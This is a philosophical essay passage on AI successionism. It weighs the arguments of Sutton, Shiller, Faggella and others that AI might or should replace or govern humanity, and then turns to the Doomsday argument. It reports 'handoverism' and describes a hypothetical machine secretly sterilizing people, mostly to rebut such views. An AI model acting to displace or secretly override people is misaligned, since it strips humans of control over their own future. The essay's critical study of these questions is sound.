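Convergence Analysis considers defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of potential for value anywhere in the universe, without mentioning humanity. Under that definition, the death of every human might not count as one if benevolent aliens would have settled our part of the universe instead. Convergence Analysis prefers Ord's definition, which refers to humanity's potential, and accepts the odd result that an "existential catastrophe" might in theory not be bad at all.

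The choice of definition affects only what the event is called. Someone who wants humans to exist in a thousand years does not get that outcome in any row of the table.

### Inevitable, permissible or best

Successionists, who accept or welcome such a replacement, tend to conflate the claim that it is inevitable with the claim that it would be permissible to let it happen and the much stronger claim that it would be the best outcome available.

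The roboticist Hans Moravec, who introduced the idea of "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name, mostly argued that artificial successors would take humanity's place. You On AI Field Guide's *Mind Children* quotes his description of a world where the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He recommended that people face this with the calm of a parent whose work is done.

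Richard Sutton, who has won computer science's highest award, gave a more explicit argument in 2025 to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or shared point of view directs humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around gain resources and power.

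He concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. The argument is weaker than he suggests. Countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without a world government, so the lack of a world government doesn't prove that nobody can stop a technology. And even if all four steps are true, they imply only that someone cleverer than us will have most of the power. That someone might be an augmented human and might leave everyone else alive.

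Inevitability also wouldn't make succession good. Death has been inevitable so far, and few people conclude that they should welcome it. Sutton has separate reasons for optimism. He told Patel that the universe has gone from dust to stars, from stars to planets and from planets to life, and that people should be proud to begin a fourth stage, in which minds design other minds. Sutton (2026) repeated in a February talk, *The future of AI*, that people should embrace this step with courage and pride.

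In his view, it is "our choice" whether to count AIs as our offspring. But if it's a choice, people who choose not to aren't making a mistake. Patel also pointed out that kinship wouldn't do much to settle whether we should hand over power, since the Nazis were human and we would be alarmed to hand power to a generation of them.

Sutton is less clear about what is permissible. He told Patel that any change should be voluntary. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal writer who asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. He replied that he didn't think there was anything sacred about human DNA, which seems to conflict with his view that change should be voluntary. Sutton also asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Most parents wouldn't, but they would want the police to stop a grown-up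 child who was trying to kill them.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a milder suggestion of his, that it might be fitting to regard some AIs as citizens instead of tools. Citizens live together under the same laws, so this is an argument for sharing the world with AIs rather than leaving it to them.

The AI entrepreneur Daniel Faggella goes furthest. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he thinks AI should be developed to create a "worthy successor" to humankind. His podcast, The Trajectory, discusses which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". His view requires the successor to be worthy, and a machine that was merely powerful might not be. Someone who took that condition seriously could oppose most of the AI that companies are now building.

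### Succession and handover in 2026

Futurism quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier as saying that the few people who want AI to replace humanity hold positions of great influence. In May 2026, Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* described an invitation-only symposium on the "worthy successor", where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, objected that AI could just be a tool for people.

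Some of the evidence about influential people's views is ambiguous. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* reports that in 2014 Elon Musk hoped humans were not merely the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, a comparison Altman later used. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers took this as an endorsement of replacement, but it could also mean that machines would travel to the stars while people stayed at home.

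The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the focus on AI successors misses a larger group. According to Torres, many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successors but still want posthumans to supplant our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Anyone who stayed an ordinary human might fare much the same under either kind of successor.

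A more common view seems to be that people should survive but give up control. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that a man at a large AI company told her he would not choose permanent rule by a benevolent AI as his preferred outcome, but saw no other option and thought it better than everyone dying. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a positive case for giving up control in a guest post for Forethought. He argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result, because this would be better than locking in people's current values.

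Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls this position handoverism. Amodei had rejected it a week earlier, and Williams doubts that he meant it. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, but this is one observer's impression. Such a number would be hard to interpret because someone can expect a handover without wanting one, as the man Teslo quotes does.

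### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that replacement would be best. He assumes that people will be able to build minds like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, bias and ageing.

He then starts from a principle most people accept, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves a little by doing far greater harm to future generations, as we would if we continued to heat the planet. This holds even though our choice changes who will be born, so the people who suffer in the hotter world would otherwise never have existed.

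Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when we can do so at comparatively little sacrifice to ourselves, even if different beings will live those lives. The objection that lowering well-being is worse than failing to raise it does not apply if each choice brings different individuals into existence, because no particular individual ends up better or worse off. We can only compare a future with more well-being to one with less, and choosing the one with less is the same act whether we call it lowering well-being or failing to raise it.

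Resources are limited, so human and artificial lives compete for them. For illustration, if the land and energy behind one human life, worth 6 on a scale of 10, could support ten artificial lives worth 9 each, the same resources would yield 90 units of well-being instead of 6. Shiller concludes that once such artificial beings are possible, engineering our own extinction would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

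He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He would not bar anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether refusing to step aside would be wrong.

Shiller also answers several objections. If imperfections deepen human lives, designers could give artificial creatures the right amount of imperfection, which is unlikely to be exactly the amount evolution gave us. Medicine could improve humans instead, but it would have to work with bodies that weren't designed for easy repair and would still need farmland. If humans add to the world's diversity, artificial creatures could be more varied still, and a token number of people could stay on in small communities.

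Shiller accepts some consequences of his argument more readily than most readers will. In a footnote, he calls it about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth to make room for artificial creatures. The argument would also apply to the successors, who would have to step aside whenever somebody designed significantly better ones. Shiller grants that skeptics can read the paper as a reductio, a proof that at least one of its assumptions is wrong.

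The premise that we would lose little by being replaced is the easiest to doubt. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people do would lose its point if they knew that nobody would live after them. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, replies in effect that artificial beings could be the ones who live after us, and so could make our lives more meaningful. That could be true for a mathematician, whose theorems they would go on using, but they would be less help to a woman who has spent forty years recording her valley's songs so that her great-grandchildren can sing them.

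### Which side are you on?

Shiller thinks the wish for humanity to continue comes from bias, and compares it to favouring one's own sex or race. The philosopher Bernard Williams had already disputed this comparison in his 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice". He thought that people cannot judge humanity from the universe's point of view, because the universe doesn't have one. In his view, human activities can matter a great deal to humans, and there is no cosmic scale on which they might matter less. This is nearly the opposite of Sutton's advice to Patel to step aside from being human and look at AI as the universe would.

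Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who study our history and conclude that things here will never improve until they remove us. If the aliens are right, some humans might decide on reflection that they should help them. Williams thought the only question left to ask such people was "Which side are you on?"

To distinguish this from racism, Williams pointed out that people openly give "he's a human being" as a reason for helping someone, whereas racists and sexists have usually felt the need to add something else, such as a claim that the others are less intelligent. That isn't entirely convincing, because some racists have said openly that race is reason enough. A better defence may be that loyalty to a group does more to justify resisting removal than ruling over others. A tribe facing extinction may fight to survive without believing that it is better than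 its neighbours. Williams's argument would therefore give people a reason to refuse to die out, but not to mistreat machines that could suffer.

*Why I am not a successionist*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends a similar loyalty on different grounds. Humans evolved from chimpanzee-like animals. In the essay's alternative history, those animals instead raised llamas for meat, and the llamas became intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilized the chimp-like animals, and took over the planet. The essay compares artificial successors to the llamas and favors a future in which our actual descendants spread instead, even if they do so more slowly and with less total well-being. But it accepts that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor.

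Each side also has an unflattering explanation for the other's beliefs. Shiller suspects ordinary people of favouring their own kind. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that people who build AI feel a painful conflict between their work and its dangers, and that successionism is one of several stories that let them see themselves as heroes. Either explanation may be correct, but neither shows which side is right.

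### The rights of people alive now

Killing people to make room for other beings would be murder, however happy those beings were, and hardly any successionist writer defends it. The example of the sterilized chimps shows that killing isn't the only way to violate someone's rights. Most people would object just as strongly if a well-meaning machine secretly put contraceptives in the water.

Voluntary extinction violates nobody's rights, but it would be very hard to achieve. If 99% of eight billion people decided to have no children, 80 million people would still want them. If that group doubled every 25 years, it would reach eight billion in about 166 years. Humanity would die out only if practically everyone in every generation agreed, or if something stopped the rest from having the families they wanted.

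Shiller's proposal has this problem because it lets people have children but gives the land and energy to artificial creatures. Humans won't die out if the families who refuse to step aside can still buy what they need, and if those families can't, their extinction isn't really voluntary. It also isn't really voluntary if people slowly lose their bargaining power, without anyone having planned it, and then can't afford children.

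### Whether anyone would be there to benefit

If the successors aren't conscious, machines that enjoy nothing would replace billions of people who enjoy their lives. Shiller considers it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created a mind. He only warns that anyone who relies on this doubt may have to reconsider when people understand minds better.

Doubt alone may not be enough to reject his argument. In the illustration above, replacement produces 90 units of well-being if the successors are conscious and none if they aren't, compared with 6 if humans stay. Someone who maximized expected well-being would favour replacement once the chance of consciousness exceeded 6 in 90, or about 7%. To most people, a 93% chance of ending all experience on Earth would seem far too high. The calculation also leaves out the option to wait. Extinction can't be reversed if it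 proves to be a mistake, and waiting a few centuries to learn more about consciousness would use up very little of a future that could last for millions of years.

In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) argues that only a biological central nervous system can produce real pain, fear and love, and that a machine without these feelings could only imitate moral concern, as a psychopath does. He concludes that AI would have no rightful claim to lead, however capable it became. But he gives little argument for his claim that nobody could ever build or simulate such a nervous system. Moreover, people born unable to feel physical pain can still understand that torture is wrong. His comparison with psychopaths is more useful as a warning that kind behaviour is poor evidence of feeling, particularly in a machine trained to behave kindly.

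### Whether a superior mind would matter more

Even if artificial successors were conscious and far more capable than humans, they would not necessarily matter more. An emergency department doesn't treat a brilliant patient before an average one with the same injury, and most people would be appalled if it did.

In a 2009 article on human enhancement, Allen Buchanan discusses a threshold account of moral status, which holds that everyone who can act on reasons and answer for what they do is a person, and that all persons have equal status. Being better at reasoning doesn't make someone more of a person, just as passing a driving test by a wide margin doesn't earn someone a better licence. On this view, a superintelligence would be one more person, with the same status as a human person. Buchanan doubts that enhancement would produce beings with a higher status, partly because it's hard to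 see what a further threshold would be.

Our difficulty in seeing what a higher threshold of moral status would consist of may not show that there is none, since a pig might have the same difficulty with ours. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has raised a related problem. People usually explain why they matter more than animals by pointing to their greater mental capacities, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if greater capacities raised us above pigs and then stopped making any difference at exactly our level. If moral status rises with mental capacities, a superintelligence could stand above us roughly as we stand above pigs, and our interests would count for less whenever they conflicted with its own.

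The graded account faces an objection that doesn't depend on machines. It implies that some people already matter more than others, and that a newborn or a severely disabled adult matters less than a professor. Threshold accounts also have trouble with newborns, who can't act on reasons or be held responsible for anything, so their defenders have to appeal to something else, such as what the child will become.

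Having the same status as artificial minds wouldn't guarantee humans equal treatment. If rescuers at a fire could save either a woman with 40 years to live or an artificial mind with 10,000, they might save the mind because it has more to lose.

### Dignity that does not depend on performance

Some religious and humanist writers think it is a mistake to compare capacities at all. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, holds that a person's worth rests on a dignity everyone has because God created people in his image, not on skills, cognitive achievements or success. The note also describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. Pope Leo XIV's message for World Communications Day in 2026 adds that each person's face and voice express an identity nobody else can have.

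This view protects a newborn as fully as a professor, which neither the graded nor the simple threshold account does. But people who don't believe in God have no reason to accept its premise.

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor reaches part of the same conclusion without appealing to religion. At a conference in 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a machine without empathy, self-reflection or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She thinks the word "superhuman" encourages people to forget what they care about in one another. AI has since become much better at solving problems, but this doesn't affect her argument, which depends on her claim that an AI tool is "dark inside". If somebody built a machine with feelings and a conscience, her reasoning would count in its favour.

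Dignity also doesn't imply that there must always be humans. A government would violate people's dignity by getting rid of them because they are no longer useful, but a couple who decide not to have children don't violate anyone's dignity, and neither would a whole generation of such couples.

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, explains that legal systems recognize companies as persons because it is useful, and humans because they are human. He thinks neither reason yet justifies doing the same for AI, but that the question may eventually become whether AI will recognize us. If people were no longer useful to anyone, a superintelligence would have no practical reason to recognize them, and might do so only if it believed in something like dignity.

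### Sharing the world with digital minds

Treating artificial minds as our equals could be enough to displace humans. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could copy themselves quickly. If one mind and its copies doubled in number every month, they would outnumber humanity in 33 months. If every human and digital mind had one vote and an equal income, humans would soon have almost no influence or money, even though nobody had discriminated against them. To prevent this, a society that admitted such minds as citizens would have to limit copying or change how it distributes votes and income.

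Shulman and Bostrom describe two kinds of minds with stronger moral claims than ours. A super-beneficiary gets far more well-being than a human from the same resources, perhaps because it thinks faster, needs less or can feel much greater joy. A super-patient has a higher moral status, so its interests count for more even when they are no larger than a human's. The threshold account rules out super-patients, or at least makes them hard to imagine, but it doesn't rule out super-beneficiaries.

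If the only aim were to maximize total well-being, super-beneficiaries should get all resources, which is Shiller's conclusion on a larger scale. Shulman and Bostrom compare that with giving them 99.99% and leaving 0.01% for humans. The compromise is about 99.99% as good by that measure. For humans, it could be nearly as good as keeping everything, because an economy run by digital minds might be enormously larger than today's. If it were a million times as large, the human share would be a hundred times the size of today's entire economy.

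The case for replacement looks much weaker beside this compromise. Even if Shiller is right about well-being, extinction would add only one part in ten thousand to the total compared with letting people stay. That small gain has to be weighed against the risk that the successors feel nothing, that Williams was right about loyalty, or that humans have a dignity which no total can outweigh. Shiller already accepts part of the compromise by conceding that some people could remain in small communities.

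The compromise requires the minds with 99.99% of the resources to keep respecting humanity's claim to the rest long after humans have lost the power to enforce it. The way people treat chimpanzees is not an encouraging precedent, because chimpanzees are endangered even though people could give them ample forest at a trivial cost to the world economy.

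## Probability arguments about which minds humans should count themselves among

Even if artificial minds would matter as much as people, it is still an open question whether there will ever be many of them. Some philosophers and physicists think we can partly answer it from the fact that we are human and alive now. They treat themselves as a random sample from a reference class.

### The Doomsday argument

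Bostrom writes in *The Doomsday Argument* that the physicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first but didn't publish it. The philosopher John Leslie set it out in print in 1989, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott published his own version in 1993.

Bostrom explains the idea with two urns. One holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. The chance of drawing that number was one in ten with the small urn and one in a million with the large one, so the odds are 100,000 to 1 that the ball came from the small urn.

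Suppose that about 100 billion people have lived so far, making someone alive today roughly the 100 billionth person. Suppose also that the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that both seem equally likely beforehand. If we treat our place in the order of births as a random draw, the chance of having any particular place is one in 200 billion if the total is small and one in 200 trillion if it is large. Our place is therefore 1,000 times as likely if the total is small, which raises the probability of the smaller total from 50% to 99.9%.

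The result depends on the starting estimate. A starting estimate of 5% for the smaller total rises to about 98%, while one of 0.1% rises to about 50%. Leslie claims only that the end is more likely to be near than we thought, and that we should take more care to prevent it.

Gott's version leaves out the starting estimate. *A grim reckoning* (Gott, 1997) describes his visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Nothing was special about the date of his visit, so he gave himself a 50% chance of being there during the middle half of the wall's life. If he was, the wall would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years later. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and the same reasoning gives them a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

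Bostrom objects to Gott's method because we usually know more than a thing's age. A terrorist with explosives and a plan to blow up Stonehenge tonight shouldn't expect it to last for thousands of years just because it is old. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, tested the method on 20 years of Broadway shows. The method gave some new shows a 97.5% chance of closing within 156 days, but the chance based on the records was only 78%. Leslie's version avoids this problem because it starts from whatever else we know.

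A more obvious objection is that people ten thousand years ago would have reached the wrong conclusion from the same argument. Bousso (2015), in *It Is Easy To Predict The Future*, accepts this but replies that if everyone who ever lives bets against being among the first 0.1% of humans, 99.9% will win. He then makes the same bet about a different group, "intelligent objects, human or artificial".

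### Humans only, or all minds

The argument's conclusion about superintelligence depends on which group of minds humans count themselves among. Suppose three possible futures seem equally likely beforehand, and any artificial minds come after us.

| Future | Probability beforehand | If only humans count | If artificial minds count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion humans, and then nobody | 33% | 50% | 99.8% |
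| 200 billion humans, and then almost 200 trillion artificial minds | 33% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 200 trillion humans and no artificial minds | 33% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

If only humans count, the argument implies that few more humans will live, but it doesn't show what will come after them. Machines might replace people or, as Bostrom mentions, people might turn into something else. If posthumans belong to a different reference class, the argument shows only that this change will probably come before vastly more humans have lived.

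If humans should count themselves among a group that includes artificial minds, a future full of such minds is as improbable as one full of humans. Bousso reaches this conclusion and considers it extremely unlikely that a much larger or longer-lived civilization of thinking machines will supplant us. Gott poses the question "Why am I not an intelligent machine or genetically engineered?" to anyone who expects new technology to give our lineage a billion-year future.

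An artificial mind could also use the argument. According to the forum post *Will an AGI ASI adopt the doomsday argument*, an AI might notice that it would be exceptionally early if the number of AIs kept growing exponentially. If it were the thousandth AI, it could conclude with 95% confidence that there would never be more than 20,000. It would be badly wrong if trillions followed, just as people ten thousand years ago would have been wrong to reason this way about humans.

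### Why no class is obviously right

*The Noonday Argument* (2021) notes that there is no consensus on a reference class, and that proposals range from all possible sentient beings to people exactly identical to your current self. Bostrom argues that both extremes fail.

*Observation Selection Theory* shows what goes wrong with the narrowest reference class. Suppose three rooms hold one person each. Under one theory, two of the three people have black beards, and under another, only one does. A man who finds he has a black beard should favour the first theory by two to one. But if his reference class contains only people in exactly his position, everyone in it has a black beard under either theory, so he learns nothing from his beard about which theory is right. Scientists who used such a narrow class could learn very little from observation in a universe large enough to contain every kind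 of observer.

The widest reference class, all humans who ever live, leads to strange predictions. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom imagines that Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, billions of descendants will follow. A serpent tells them that the risk of pregnancy must be less than one in a billion, because pregnancy would make them the first two of billions of people, which is a very unlikely position to be in. The serpent's reasoning is sound if Adam and Eve use this reference class, but hardly anyone would advise them to rely on it.

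Perhaps we can use several reference classes. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) compares birth order with latitude. Someone born at 56° north can count how many people in a group were born further south and use this to estimate how many were born further north. She can do this for any group she belongs to, as long as she doesn't choose it in a biased way. Leslie similarly thought the right class depends on what we want to predict.

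This works when each class is used for a different question, but sometimes two classes are used for the same one. Bostrom's example is the class of people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose five billion people have known this so far, everyone born from now on will learn it, and humanity will end after either 10 billion more births or a trillion more. If the class is all humans, the totals are 110 billion and 1,100 billion, so our position favours the earlier end by 10 to 1. If the class is people who know about Crick and Watson, the totals are 15 billion and 1,005 billion, and the odds are 67 to 1. Both classes will end on the same day, so the two odds can't both be right.

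It is even harder to say where artificial minds belong. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* points out that descendants with computers in their brains might fall outside our reference class, in which case the argument wouldn't count against their colonizing the galaxy. Someone who replaced 1% of her neurons every month might leave the class at some point, but nobody could say in which month. The forum notes *Anthropic reasoning intro notes on Bostrom* describe a scenario in which we discover trillions of self-replicating probes in the galaxy and can't agree on whether they are conscious. It would be odd if our forecast for our own species depended on whether they are.

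Bostrom also suggests counting brief moments of experience instead of whole lives. A mind running on a faster computer would then count for more, because it has more experience in each hour. If artificial minds belonged in the reference class, they could account for most of its moments even with people outnumbering them.

Bostrom's own solution is to let the reference class depend on a person's situation. Someone today who wonders whether humanity will survive is in a different situation from someone in the distant future who knows that it did. The person today may therefore leave the future person out of the class, and the Doomsday argument's conclusion no longer follows. Bostrom shows only that this choice is permissible. He suspects that part of it will always be subjective, much as reasonable people can start with different estimates of the same risk. That seems right, but it means the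 argument can persuade only people who already accept a wide enough class.

### Whether existing is itself evidence

Another reply avoids choosing a reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for worlds with more observers, in proportion to how many they contain. A world with 1,000 times as many people offers 1,000 times as many chances to be one of them. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom traces this reply to a 1992 paper by Dennis Dieks.

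In the example with 100 billion people so far, it cancels the Doomsday argument exactly.

| | Total of 200 billion | Total of 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Relative odds beforehand | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply for existing at all | 1 | 1,000 |
| Multiply for being about the 100 billionth person | 1,000 | 1 |
| Relative odds afterwards | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The odds are even again, so we keep whatever we believed before. The three futures in the earlier table also go back to one-third each, whether or not artificial minds count. Olum regards this as an advantage, since someone who knows she isn't a chimpanzee shouldn't need to know how clever chimpanzees are to work out the fate of humans.

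The dispute is about whether we should treat people who might have existed the same way as people who do exist. Olum illustrates it with a large pool of volunteers. An experimenter tosses a coin and puts ten volunteers in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. If she picked everyone at random, being picked favours tails by 100 to 1 and your low room number favours heads by the same amount, so the odds are even. But if she had promised to include you whatever happened, only your room number is evidence about the coin, and it makes heads 99% likely. Olum thinks real life is like the random selection because nobody's existence was guaranteed.

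Bostrom replies that this case also differs from real life, because a volunteer who isn't picked sits in a waiting room and knows it, whereas nobody could ever find out that she doesn't exist. The difference is real, but it isn't clear why it should settle the question. If the experimenter killed the unpicked volunteers in their sleep, the people in the numbered rooms would still have good reason to think, before seeing their numbers, that a thousand had been picked.

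### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to the self-indication assumption is a thought experiment set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two, and the evidence so far favours neither. One theory implies that there are a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. As the physicists prepare a simple experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because the self-indication assumption already makes the theory with more observers about a trillion times more likely.

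The Doomsday argument can't cancel this shift, because the people in the story know their place among humans but not how many observers elsewhere in the universe came before them.

Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories were about equally likely beforehand. But he suggests that theories involving enormous numbers might deserve less credence from the start. If a stranger promises ten million dollars tomorrow in return for one dollar today, we trust him less than if he promises ten dollars.

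*The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, by Bostrom and Ćirković, tells a second story about the philosopher, in which the two theories agree about the size of the universe but disagree about how densely observers fill it. A dislike of large universes therefore no longer helps to choose between them. The philosopher bets $10,000 against $1,000 on the theory with more observers and loses. The experiment had only a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, but she began at a trillion to one in favour of her theory, so she still favours it by a million to one and gladly bets again.

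This is a serious problem for the self-indication assumption, but its opponents have a similar one. The forum post *The unpresumptuous philosopher* argues that rejecting the assumption leads to equally ridiculous certainty, as in the serpent's advice to Eve. In Olum's example, a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, and we firmly resolve to colonize space and multiply enormously if it does. By the logic of the Doomsday argument, the explosion would make us improbably early among all humans, so we should expect the star not to explode. Bostrom can reject both kinds of certainty, but only by allowing people to choose different reference classes.

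### What birth order can say about the future

Even someone who accepts the Doomsday argument learns little about when or how humanity might end, because the argument concerns the number of future births rather than the number of years. If 100 billion more people were to be born, a population of eight billion with 80-year lifespans would reach that total in 1,000 years. A population of eight million with the same lifespans would take a million years, as would eight billion people who each lived for 80,000 years. The argument is therefore as consistent with a small or very long-lived humanity, provided for by machines, as it is with early extinction.

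It also doesn't show which dangers are real. Olum points out that the main danger comes from having the means to destroy ourselves without good safeguards, and that the number of people who lived before we acquired those means hardly matters. Evidence about the safeguards should count for much more than our place in the order of births, especially when experts disagree about whether that place is evidence of anything.

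The argument could still affect a decision about successors. With totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion, the larger future would contain 1,000 times as many minds but would become 1,000 times less likely than the smaller one. Each would then contribute the same amount to the expected number of minds, so the larger future's size would no longer give it an advantage. But this matters only to someone who already thinks that the additional minds would be valuable, which the calculation does not show.

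Membership in the statistical reference class doesn't determine whose fate matters. We might exclude chimpanzees from the class because they can't wonder about their place in history, but it would still be wrong to torture one. We might also include artificial minds that reason exactly as we do, only to discover later that they feel nothing.
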